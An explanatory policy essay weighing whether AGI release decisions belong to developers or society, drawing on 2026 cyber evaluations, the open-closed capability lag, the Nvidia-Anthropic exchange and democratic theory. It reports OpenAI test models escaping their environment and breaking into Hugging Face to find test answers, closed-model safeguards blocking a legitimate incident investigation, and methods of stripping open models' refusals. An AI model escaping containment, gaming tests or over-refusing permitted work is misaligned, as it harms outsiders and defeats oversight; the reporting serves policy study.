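# Who should decide whether AGI is released openly: society or competing developers?

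## What is being decided, and who decides it now?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. A company that has trained such a system, or one approaching it, must decide whether outsiders may use it, on what terms, and whether they may have their own copy. Most writers treat this as a dispute between "open" and "closed" AI. So far it has concerned frontier models, the most capable that exist at a given time, but a developer of AGI would face the same choice with greater consequences. People disagree about which release policy is best and about whether competing companies should choose it or society should, through governments, international agreements or a direct public decision.

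### The options in front of a developer

In a non-release, the developer keeps the model inside the company, where only staff can use it for their work. In a closed release, the company sells access but keeps the model on computers it controls. Customers send requests through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send requests, and the company can monitor those requests, change the model or cut customers off. In an open release, the company publishes the model itself for anyone to download, run and modify.

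Staged release moves between these positions over time. In late October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI unveiled its model Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish it in full on 4 November, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Until then people could use the model only through Moonshot's apps and API, and nobody outside the company could check the model's test scores, as Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot's launch post described how, before publication, the company had measured and deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw).

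On a Carnegie Council podcast, Elizabeth Seger of the British think tank Demos objected to treating the choice as all or nothing. A rule can cover the most capable models and exempt small ones. A developer can keep a model closed at first, study its effects and open it later. It can also let outsiders adapt a model through an API without giving them the model itself.

### What publishing the weights does

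An open release consists of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about three trillion of them. Seger compares weights to an mp3 file, which is a meaningless string of digits without a player. Weights likewise need software, called inference code, to run. Training a leading model can cost billions of dollars, but anyone who downloads the weights gets the result for free. They can then change the model's behaviour through further training, known as fine-tuning, which takes comparatively little data and computing power.

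Many people call this "open-source AI", but strictly, that term means the developer also publishes code and information about the training data. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) uses a looser definition of an open model, which requires only that its weights be widely available, even if the licence restricts how people may use it. The distinction matters because, as Seger observes, most of the harms that worry critics require only the weights, while many of the benefits that supporters expect also require the training code and documentation.

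Published software cannot be recalled either, but its makers can usually limit the damage from a flaw by issuing a fix, because most users want it. Someone who wants a model for its dangerous abilities has no reason to replace the old copy. Kapoor and colleagues note that a developer and the sites that host its weights can stop new downloads but cannot revoke the copies people already have and can share. Limits on who may download are also hard to enforce, and they cite Meta's release of LLaMA 1 in March 2023 as an example.

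Safeguards also weaken when a model's weights are published. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and a closed developer adds filters and monitoring around the model. Published weights do not include those filters or that monitoring, and fine-tuning can undo the training. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had little need for fine-tuning when it tested two open-weight models in 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, and that repeating the request a few times overcame the refusal. Closed models have a similar weakness when customers can fine-tune them, but the company can still withdraw access.

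The developer also cannot see what people do with a published model on their own machines. Firms that rent out computing power could do some monitoring of well-known open models on the developer's behalf, though a determined user can avoid those firms. A company can therefore decide later to publish a model it has kept closed, but it cannot effectively control a model after publishing it.

### Marginal risk

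An irreversible release may add little danger if people already have other ways to do the same harm. The added danger is called marginal risk, and it is measured against what people could already do with existing models and tools, including web search. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that most earlier studies had not clearly measured marginal risk. Their review covers the models of early 2024, so its findings about the evidence do not carry over to the models of 2026, but the test they proposed still applies.

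Judging each open release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to the level that already exists, has a weakness when releases come in series. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that each increase can look acceptable even when their total does not. The report is a review of the science with an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It adds that marginal risk is hard to estimate before release, partly because testers must allow for what a model could do once someone has removed its safeguards.

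The baseline also depends on rivals. Once one company has published a model with a given ability, the next company to publish a similar one adds little to what is already available, and can truthfully say so. A developer that applies the test only to its own release never has to account for the combined effect of all the releases.

### Two questions that come apart

Whether open release is the right policy and who should choose the policy are separate questions. A person can favor open release and still want a parliament to decide, or think it reckless and still deny that the state has the right to forbid it. Recent history includes an example of every combination of answers.

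European legislators made a collective choice for openness when they exempted open models from some of the obligations in the EU's AI Act, as Kapoor and colleagues recorded after the negotiations. The choice was a mild one, since the exemption makes open release easier but doesn't require it. The US government made a collective choice in the other direction in June 2026, when it ordered the American company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that the government used export controls for this order. Anthropic already kept Mythos closed, and the order restricted access further.

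Moonshot decided for itself to release Kimi K3.1 Pro openly, just as Anthropic had decided for itself in April 2026 to give Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted cyber defenders. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) explains that the company expected other models to catch up and wanted to give defenders a head start. Those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

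The head start lasted about five months. By September, the Chinese company Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.3, which could also build complete exploits without human help. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in that comparison, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already published its own assessment of the model's hacking ability.

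### Who could decide

The possible deciders differ in how many people they answer to. From the narrowest to the widest, they are:

- One developer, choosing for its own model.
- An industry agreement, in which several developers bind themselves to the same rule. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but a framework sets out how one company plans to manage its own risks, which falls short of an agreement between rivals.
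- A national government, acting through a law, a regulator or an order to a particular company.
- A group of states, acting through a treaty or through common legislation such as the AI Act.
- The public directly, through a referendum or a citizens' assembly, in which residents drawn by lot hear evidence and deliberate.

In December 2026, the decision still rests mainly with individual developers. Moonshot set its own publication date and Anthropic chose its own testers. Neither choice was determined by a treaty or a popular vote. Bengio and colleagues found at the start of the year that most measures to manage AI risk were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to turn some of them into law. Governments sometimes intervene, as Washington did with Mythos, and they also apply pressure without a formal order. On 8 December, Anthropic said it would block all customers from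 using its Claude models for work on breaking encryption. Martin reports that this announcement followed accounts of the National Security Agency urging AI companies to curb such research.

### How far open models trail closed ones

One company's refusal to publish a model keeps a capability out of general circulation only until another company publishes a model that matches it. The open-closed lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it.

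The strongest models are closed. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models' scores on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323. Chinese companies have held the open-weight lead for most of the second half of 2026, first with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and then with Moonshot's Kimi models. The leading laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released, so public release dates understate the gap between what they have and what anyone can download.

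AISI's July 2026 estimate covers only hacking ability. It put open models four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from those suited to a novice with some technical background to those suited to a specialist with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February.

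The upper figure comes from simulated company networks. The main one, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps in sequence and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Across ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released a little under seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it had few such networks and could not tell from a stalled run whether the model lacked hacking skill or had lost track of a long plan. The networks also had no active defenders. However, AISI did not tune the open models for the tests, so it probably underrated them slightly.

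The July figure did not show whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models had made in April. At first they did not. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot's July model reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5.

Its successor closed much of that distance. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, the new model performs about as well as Mythos 5, Anthropic's closed model from June, on three new and better-protected networks. On the easiest, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, but that is too few runs to rank them. Neither completed the attack on the hardest network, though two newer OpenAI models had. Kimi declined none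 of the tasks, even though Moonshot had reduced its ability to write exploits before releasing it. AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models "has broadly held" because both had improved a great deal.

Other groups get different numbers. The research organisation Epoch AI places models on a common scale built from many benchmarks and lists its successive estimates in *Open-weight models*. Barry applies a version of that scale to hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. CAISI uses its own set of tests and has produced one of the longer estimates, for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

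| Source | Date | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 93 days |

The estimates differ partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones, probably because developers can prepare their models for questions they have seen. The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights and 93 days behind by 3 December, only because 29 days had passed without a better open model. Epoch AI's estimate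 of the general lag grew slightly between October 2025 and May 2026, while AISI's estimate for hacking shrank.

The lag gives people who defend computer networks time to prepare before an ability reaches everyone without the developer's safeguards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose assessment Martin quotes, expects open-weight models to match today's most capable closed models in 2027.

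## Why does the choice matter to people outside the company?

A hospital that has never bought an AI service can still lose its computer systems to an attacker who runs an open model. A government that relies on a closed model can lose access when the developer withdraws it, or when the developer's own government intervenes, as the US government did with Mythos in June 2026. Neither the hospital nor the dependent government had any part in the release decision. Economists call harm to people outside a decision a negative externality, and open and closed release both produce it.

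### What closed release costs outsiders

If a few companies hold all the strongest models, they decide who may use them, for what purpose and at what price. In an essay from about 2024, the London think tank Chatham House called this concentration of power a fundamental risk of AI, and complained that a list of AI dangers by DeepMind researchers mentioned it only indirectly. The essay points out that a typical customer pays one of a handful of AI providers, which in turn pays one of an even smaller group of cloud companies. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, made a similar complaint in July 2026, calling the leading closed laboratories "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue" and accusing them of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

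Customers who build their work around a closed model also become dependent on its supplier, who can change or retire it. AISI lists protection from this among the benefits of open weights, along with being able to run a model privately so that no data goes back to the developer. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya uses both open and closed models. It explains in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that open weights matter for legally privileged material that cannot leave its own systems, and for work that a court or regulator may later want to audit.

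Whole countries can be in the same position as these customers. According to the think tank ORF Middle East, only a few hundred approved organisations have access to the American models that are best at hacking and cyber defence. It says most states may have no realistic near-term option except to build their cyber defences on open models. Small language communities also have little commercial influence over large suppliers. Chatham House gives the example of Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation that uses open-source technology to build its own AI systems and keep control of its language data.

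Open release only partly relieves this dependence. Chatham House concedes that creating a new model is prohibitively expensive and puts its hopes in adapting existing ones, which is cheaper. A ministry that runs a Kimi model on its own computers can keep that copy for good, but it still needs Moonshot for the next version and a chipmaker for the hardware. Because Chinese companies publish the strongest open models, some of the dependence moves to China. In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, the cybersecurity analyst Sherman (2026) defends American access to those models but accepts that they could contain backdoors, which are flaws planted for later use.

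### The July 2026 exchange

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 made these arguments public. The model came close to the best American ones, and the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models, as Forlini (2026) wrote in *Fortune*. On 24 July, Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) urged policymakers not to restrict open models. Its 25 signatories were companies, investors and industry groups, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and the security company CrowdStrike. Three days later Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who denied that the company had ever sought a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

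The two documents have more in common than the publicity around them suggested. For example, both sides want targeted measures against the abuse of distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's outputs.

| Issue | Nvidia letter | Anthropic reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Organisations can build on an advanced model without training one | Accepts this | Agreement |
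| Competition | Rivalry lowers costs and spreads the gains | Accepts this for at least some uses | Broad agreement |
| Customer control | Users keep their data and avoid being tied to one supplier | Accepts this | Agreement |
| Withdrawal | Developers lose control of released weights, but prohibition is the wrong response | Nobody can withdraw the weights, and monitoring is very difficult | Agreement on the fact, not on its weight |
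| Attack and defence | Defenders need models comparable to the attackers' | Attackers may gain more, especially in biology | Empirical dispute |
| Safeguards | Many outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses | Openness may make safeguards harder to develop | Empirical dispute |
| Single points of failure | Reliance on a few closed models makes each failure more serious | No direct answer | Open |
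| Testing | Protections should follow demonstrated harms | All sufficiently capable models should face tests before release | Partly a dispute about values |
| Distillation | Targeted legal and commercial rules | The same | Agreement |

The two sides disagree about testing because they put the burden of proof in different places. The signatories want evidence of harm before any restriction, while Amodei wants tests before release because a developer cannot undo it. Better data would narrow the dispute but not end it, because people would still disagree about how much unproven danger is acceptable.

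Data could settle more of the argument about attack and defence. The signatories reason from open-source software, where many people can inspect a program and find and fix its flaws. Amodei doubts that biology works this way. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while defences would take years even if all went well. He compares the defensive effort to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into use. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers within days, so the signatories' reasoning could hold for software but not for biology. Amodei presents his fear as a question that needs testing.

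Both sides also had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, called the whole discussion "extremely opportunistic". Mishcon de Reya objected to the mandatory testing in Amodei's proposal because a rich laboratory can absorb the cost more easily than a small open-source team. The firm acknowledged that Amodei's suggested exemption for less capable models is a genuine attempt to address this, but it did not want AI laboratories to set the threshold on their own.

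Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government could gain permanent military superiority or the means to repress its own people more deeply. This fear has little to do with open release, since in his view the most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. The signatories also fear concentrated power, but they worry about a few private suppliers rather than hostile governments.

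### How much open models help attackers

On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. One of their two tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest closed models reached it in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

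The agencies ran the other test on a simulated network called "The Last Ones". Kimi K3 got about halfway through the attack on average and completed it in one of ten attempts. The two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times out of ten. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. They cautioned that the simulation did not penalise models for setting off alarms and that its designers had deliberately left a path to the goal.

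The agencies switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers use those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A would-be criminal therefore had a choice between a stronger model that would often refuse and a weaker one that would try, so the scores understate how useful the open model was to that person. TechInformed reported that Moonshot later published Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence.

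Real attacks increased over the same months. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers connect an AI model to automated hacking tools that security testers originally designed. The NCSC attributed the attacks' low cost largely to the availability of these tools and of "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Resellers provide illicit access to closed models, so open release cannot explain the whole rise, and the NCSC did not say how many attacks used each route.

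The NCSC also found no new kinds of weakness in these incidents. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them, and the tools are noisy enough to detect easily, at least for now. AI has made attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper, which hurts organisations that used to get away with neglecting the basics. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects attackers to benefit more than defenders in the short term because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. His judgement supports Amodei's doubt about the letter, but it covers only the short term, so the signatories could still be right later.

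At advertised rates, a full-length run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far as the other two, but an attacker can run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. A school or charity using the same models for ordinary work saves just as much.

### The Hugging Face incident

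The best-documented case of an open model helping a defender also dates from July 2026. An autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts a large public collection of models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff used AI to reconstruct the intruder's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent the material to leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

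The staff then ran the open Chinese model GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. With AI, they finished a job in hours that would usually take days. Because the model ran locally, neither the attacker's data nor the passwords and keys mentioned in the log left the company.

Five days after that disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger internal prototype could hack, and had deliberately made them less likely to refuse such work. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. OpenAI had never intended to release the prototype. Keeping a model inside the company therefore protects outsiders only as long as the company can contain it.

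Sherman argues that the episode shows a hidden drawback of banning Chinese models, since a ban would have left Hugging Face with only the tools that had failed. Mishcon de Reya concludes more broadly that a vendor's safeguards constrain people who follow the rules but do little to stop a state, an insider or a laboratory that has switched them off. Hugging Face was more cautious, saying the experience was not an argument against safety measures on closed models. It advised other defenders to vet a capable model and have it ready on their own machines before an attack.

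Closed developers could instead give trusted defenders wider access. After the incident, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme for approved security teams. Mishcon de Reya also favours tiered access, with real accountability for those who receive it. ORF Middle East objects that whoever draws up a list of approved organisations cannot predict who will be attacked next. Hugging Face, for example, was admitted only after it had been attacked.

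The case supports giving defenders a capable open model, but it does not show that they need the strongest one. GLM-5.2 was good enough despite being several months behind the best closed models. Aspen Digital cites other tests, by Graphistry and Semgrep, in which GLM-5.2 did well against leading closed models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities, at half the cost. Attackers also benefit from finding vulnerabilities, so these results support both sides of the dispute.

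### Whether safeguards survive modification

A developer can test a model before publishing it, but a hostile user may alter it afterwards. OpenAI tried to anticipate this before it released its open model gpt-oss in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as a skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They trained the model further until it refused almost no unsafe requests but kept its general ability. They then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

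In biology, the altered model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. The non-profit SecureBio helped run four more tests, on which the altered model roughly matched o3 on average and scored three to five points above DeepSeek's open R1 model. The altered model was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In hacking, the extra training made little difference, and no model could complete any of the simulated networks without hints.

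OpenAI had already placed o3 below its "High" capability level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers judged the same of gpt-oss, even in its altered form. OpenAI published the weights. OpenAI was judging its own product, with SecureBio as a partial outside check. The researchers noted that most of their tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. They had not retrained rival open models in the same way, so the comparison probably underrated those rivals and overstated what gpt-oss added.

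Those findings describe the models of August 2025. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack without any hostile retraining, although on a different network. Wallace and colleagues had warned that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued. They said developers should consider both a model's absolute danger and how much danger it adds beyond existing models.

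Later work confirms that safeguards are easy to remove. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models with up to eight billion weights each. The team could make every model comply with harmful requests, even the five versions that other researchers had specially hardened, and none lost more than a tenth of its score on a test of general ability in the process.

A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Researchers from Oxford, the non-profit EleutherAI and AISI removed text on dangerous subjects before training began. Co-author Stephen Casper said this left the model with nothing to build dangerous abilities on, even when someone tried to train it further (quoted in University of Oxford, 2025). OpenAI had less success with a milder version. It roughly halved several biology datasets used to train gpt-oss, but the model still did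 about as well in biology as a comparable closed model whose data it had not reduced. Removing only half the material may not have been enough.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a third method, which the research company AE Studio developed with Anthropic. During training, only a separate group of artificial neurons learns from text on a sensitive subject such as virology. The developer can later delete that group and the knowledge with it. Deletion worked about as well as filtering the text out of the training data, and the knowledge was about as hard to restore. A developer could in principle publish the reduced model and keep the full one for vetted laboratories.

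The largest model in those experiments had five billion weights, about one six-hundredth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text and did not test them on real tasks. They also warn that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate. Hacking is a likely example, because it draws on the same skills as ordinary programming.

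### How the balance shifts as models approach AGI

Access to AI becomes more valuable as models can do more. A company that loses its AI supplier today loses a useful tool, but if AGI did most of the company's skilled work, it would lose much of its workforce. A country that relied on AGI to the same extent could lose much of its economy. Published weights would protect against such losses, provided the user had enough computing power to run them. If computing power were scarce, the owners of the largest data centres would gain most from an open AGI, and control over chips would replace some of the control developers now have over models.

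The danger from misuse would grow too, even if nobody trained the model to cause harm. When Wallace and colleagues examined why gpt-oss failed at hacking, they found mostly general failings: it managed time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early. A system that could do most intellectual work as well as a skilled person would have largely overcome these. The same improvement would help defenders, but they must also persuade organisations to install software fixes and, in biology, manufacture and distribute physical protection.

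An AGI could also do harm that none of its users intended, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face. OpenAI responded by deactivating the prototype, encrypting it and restricting researchers' access. Nobody could do that to a published model running on thousands of private machines. But outside researchers could study an open AGI directly and might find a dangerous tendency that its developer had missed or concealed.

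Tests also go out of date quickly. Kimi K3 succeeded on a network with a path to the goal deliberately built in. By 1 December, two closed models had solved AISI's hardest network, which contained no planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC responded with a warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). An assessment from July is therefore a poor guide to the models a developer might publish the following summer, and a worse guide to AGI.

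The existing tests also do not measure whether wide access favours attackers or defenders, which is what most divides Amodei from the letter's signatories. They record what one model can do against a fixed target, but the balance depends on what happens when large numbers of attackers and defenders have the same model and respond to each other. In biology, it also depends on how fast governments can produce vaccines. The harms of concentrated power are even harder to compare, because there is no agreed measure of how much independence a country loses by relying on a foreign supplier. Releasing an AGI openly would provide much better evidence on attack and defence, but the developer could not take the weights back if attackers proved to have the advantage.

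## What is the case for deciding together?

Supporters of open release often call it democratic because it puts a model in many hands. Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of the image-generation company Stability AI, defended publishing its model by warning against "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) point out in *Democratising AI* that this justifies spreading the technology but doesn't settle who should decide whether to release it. They distinguish four things that could be shared more widely: use of AI, participation in building it, its profits, and influence over decisions about it. They give influence priority because they argue that the other three are good only if the people who live with the results want them. A public with real influence might vote to restrict a model, as publics restrict some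 medicines. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) applies this reasoning to release and concludes that influence over the decision "can and likely should be distributed away from private labs".

Deciding together is therefore compatible with any release policy. Four arguments support it.

| Ground | General premise | Premise about release | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | People whom a decision exposes to serious risk should have a say in it | Releasing or withholding AGI exposes people far outside the company | Those people should have a say in the release |
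| Irreversibility | A step that nobody can undo needs wider consent than one that people can correct later | Nobody can recall published weights | Open release needs wider consent than closed release |
| Bias | People who profit from a choice are poor judges of its effect on others | Developers profit from the way they release | Developers should not be the only judges |
| Many deciders | When any one of many can act alone, the most optimistic decides for all | Any developer with a capable model can publish it | One decision should bind them all |

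### A say for the people at risk

The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal, a former White House adviser, make a broad version of the argument from exposure in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (2024), which Harvard's Ash Center also published as *AGI and Democracy*. They define AGI as a system that matches the median human at every cognitive task, which is a lower standard than skilled work but covers more tasks. They argue that the people are sovereign in a democracy, yet a few people at a few companies are choosing to build a technology that could change economies and politics more than any earlier invention. No board of directors, they say, can represent everyone whose life AGI will alter. They want a "democratic greenlight", in which the public first decides whether it wants AGI at all, because they think safety rules would not be enough if companies had already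 made that choice. They cite human cloning to show that societies can hold a technology back.

Lazar and Pascal also distinguish democratic input from democratic control. A company that consults the public still chooses the questions and decides when to ask them. Lazar and Pascal expect investors who have put tens of billions of dollars into a company to set its agenda, whatever its legal structure, and they cite OpenAI's 2023 governance crisis. They want public oversight and a well-funded "public option", a developer that works only in the public interest.

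Their essay is about building AGI, and public approval of building it would not amount to approval of publishing its weights. The reasoning is also too broad. Companies often make choices with wide effects, and few people think the first smartphone needed a referendum. The argument needs a way to identify which effects give people a claim to be heard.

The case for deciding together can draw on the all-affected principle from political philosophy, which holds that everyone whom a decision affects should be able to influence it. A version in the Roman law code of Justinian reads "what touches all must be approved by all". *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces its modern use to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who thought it very likely the best general principle for deciding whom a democracy should include. Dahl also recognized that people who pay more tax might use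 the principle to claim more votes. A Latin American friend of his suggested, half seriously, that it should also let Latin Americans take part in US elections.

Philosophers who accept the principle disagree about how much must be at stake. On the loosest reading, any possible effect on any interest is enough. Mark Warren limits the principle to essential interests, above all people's ability to develop and govern their own lives. A rival company that loses customers to a free model would get a say only on the loose reading. A person at risk from an engineered pandemic would get a say on every reading. Arguably, the population of a country whose economy would fail if a foreign supplier withdrew its AGI would too. The principle therefore applies to closed release as well as open release.

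They also disagree about how much influence people should get. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby examine whether the votes of people with more at stake should count for more. For AGI, this could give countries with poor hospitals and weak computer security more say than the countries where the developers are based. Influence can also take weaker forms than a vote, such as a right to speak at a hearing or a legal requirement that the decision-maker consider the effects on outsiders.

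Publishing an AGI and withholding it both carry serious risks, and the people who bear those risks have a strong claim to help weigh one against the other. Some critics doubt that having a say is what people at risk need most. Anna Stilz, whose objections Fung and Gray summarise, notes that a minority with a vote can still lose, and that voters in a very large electorate may lack the information to defend their interests. Joseph Carens, writing about immigration, thinks that what a state decides matters more than who takes part. On this view, a firm right against reckless exposure would protect people better than a vote. But no right can protect everyone from both the risks of publishing and the risks of withholding, so somebody would still have to weigh them.

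The argument from exposure requires only that people have some influence, possibly through elected representatives, over one rare and very consequential decision. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes a much more ambitious programme, in which more people take a direct part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reply to eight sceptical arguments of this general kind, but accept that democratisation may have drawbacks.

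### Steps that nobody can undo

In 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, expecting them to do little harm and provide some hunting. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use this example in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* to illustrate the danger of one person acting alone. It also shows how much harm an irreversible mistake can do.

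Writers on AI usually conclude that developers should take more care because open release is permanent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls for rigorous cost-benefit analysis, and for independent evaluation of any model that might help someone make weapons of mass destruction. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that irreversibility makes everything a developer does before release more important. A conscientious company could meet both demands without asking anyone's consent.

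Releasing AGI openly takes away everyone's option to reverse the decision later, so it is reasonable to ask for broader agreement first. If a government permits a closed service, opponents can collect evidence of harm, win an election and have the service withdrawn. If it forbids open release, supporters can campaign to lift the ban, and the developer can still publish the model if they succeed. Once the weights are public, opponents have no comparable remedy, even if they later become a large majority.

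Withholding a model can also do permanent damage, for example if patients die before a treatment arrives. In the economic model of release in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) counts a one-off loss against open policies because they are irreversible. He notes that a closed policy could lead to such losses too, if an attacker compromised the provider, a political faction captured it, or its service failed for all its customers at once. Lazar and Pascal fear that people will gradually let a superior system set society's priorities, perhaps for good, which could also happen with a closed AGI. Permanence therefore justifies a higher bar for open release, but not one so high that a single objector can block it.

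Because rivals soon publish equivalent models, only a rule that covers all the developers can keep the option of withholding open.

### Deciders who profit

Commey models a developer as choosing the policy with the highest value of π − χJ, where π is its profit, J is the total harm and χ is the share of the harm that falls on the developer. Suppose that open release would earn a company $100 million more than closed release and cause $1 billion more harm, of which the company expects to bear 5%, or $50 million. The company would gain $50 million overall from open release, so it publishes. If it had to bear all the harm, it would lose $900 million.

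The same incentives can also make a company too restrictive. Closed release protects subscription revenue, keeps customers dependent and preserves control over the products that others build on the model. The company benefits even if secrecy makes nobody safer. Open release can win users, undercut a competitor's product or turn the company's technology into the industry standard, while other people bear the harm from misuse. Commey concludes that a laboratory's ranking of the options is "a poor proxy for the social one". Because the bias can run either way, telling developers to be more cautious isn't enough to correct it.

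Beliefs about science can bias a decision, just as money can. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) lists a belief in open science among developers' motives, alongside strategic ones. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, describes how scientists who did gain-of-function research on flu viruses responded to critics by relying on internal reviews, on reviewers whose priorities were close to their own, and on general arguments for pursuing knowledge. Armstrong considers it natural for researchers to defend their own field, but unsafe when an accident could be catastrophic.

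Developers have differed widely in the care they take. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss to run more tests. According to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of its release, without presenting comparable evaluations. Those companies may also have had good grounds for thinking their models safe, but without a shared standard outsiders can only take their word for it. Much therefore depends on each company's own judgement. This does not show that profit caused the difference in care, since all three companies had commercial reasons to publish.

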